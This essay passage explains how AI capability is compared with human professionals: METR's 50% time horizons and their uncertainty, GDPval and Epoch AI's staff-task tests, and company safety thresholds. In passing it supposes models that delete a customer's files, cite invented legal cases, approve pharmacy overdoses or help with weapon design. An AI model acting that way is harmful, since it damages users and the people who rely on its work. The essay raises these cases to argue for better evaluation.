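Some comparisons with people are worth keeping because buyers and governments want to know how much human work AI can do. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The experts average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without the background a regular employee would have.

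A time horizon has advantages over an ordinary benchmark score. It has no maximum of 100%, and most people have some idea of what a day's work is. It also assumes only that tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models. This is weaker than assuming that models fail where people do.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

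The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

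Equal increases in the time a task takes people also aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

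A 50% horizon is far from the reliability that most jobs require. METR models the chance of success, *p*, with a curve of the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* × ln(horizon / task length)

where *k* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If the curve kept the same shape all the way up, the model's 99% horizon would be about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The three minutes is therefore only an illustration of how different "usually succeeds" and "almost always succeeds" can be.

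A time horizon also doesn't show what happens when a model fails. A model that stops and reports a problem gets the same mark as one that deletes the customer's files. Nor does it show which tasks a model will fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about two hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a two-hour task can't tell from the horizon which group the task belongs to.

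### Comparing finished work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation see a model's work and a person's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. This is closer to real work than an exam, because the tasks call for things like legal briefs and engineering plans. But if a slightly clumsy brief and one that cites an invented case both lose, a win rate counts them the same. It would be useful to have the same experts also rate how much harm each piece of work would do if someone used it unchecked.

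A high general score doesn't guarantee that an employer will accept a model's work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

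### Thresholds based on human professionals

AI companies also use human professionals as reference points when deciding how dangerous a model might be. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's policy set a similar threshold for a model that would help each of its researchers as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant.

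Such thresholds make sense if the danger comes from the amount of skilled work a model can do. A model that can replace a company's researchers could speed up AI development even if it makes strange mistakes. The threshold also gives staff something more concrete to argue about than whether a model is "dangerously capable".

But a model can be dangerous before it reaches the threshold. Suppose it can do the hardest part of designing a weapon better than any specialist, but is hopeless at ordering supplies and keeping records. It would fail a test of a specialist's whole job, but a malicious person could do the easy parts himself. As well as testing the whole job, evaluators therefore need to test the dangerous steps separately, and with a person helping.

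Staying below the threshold is also no evidence that a model is safe for ordinary work. The pharmacy's model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, but it would approve dozens of overdoses a year.
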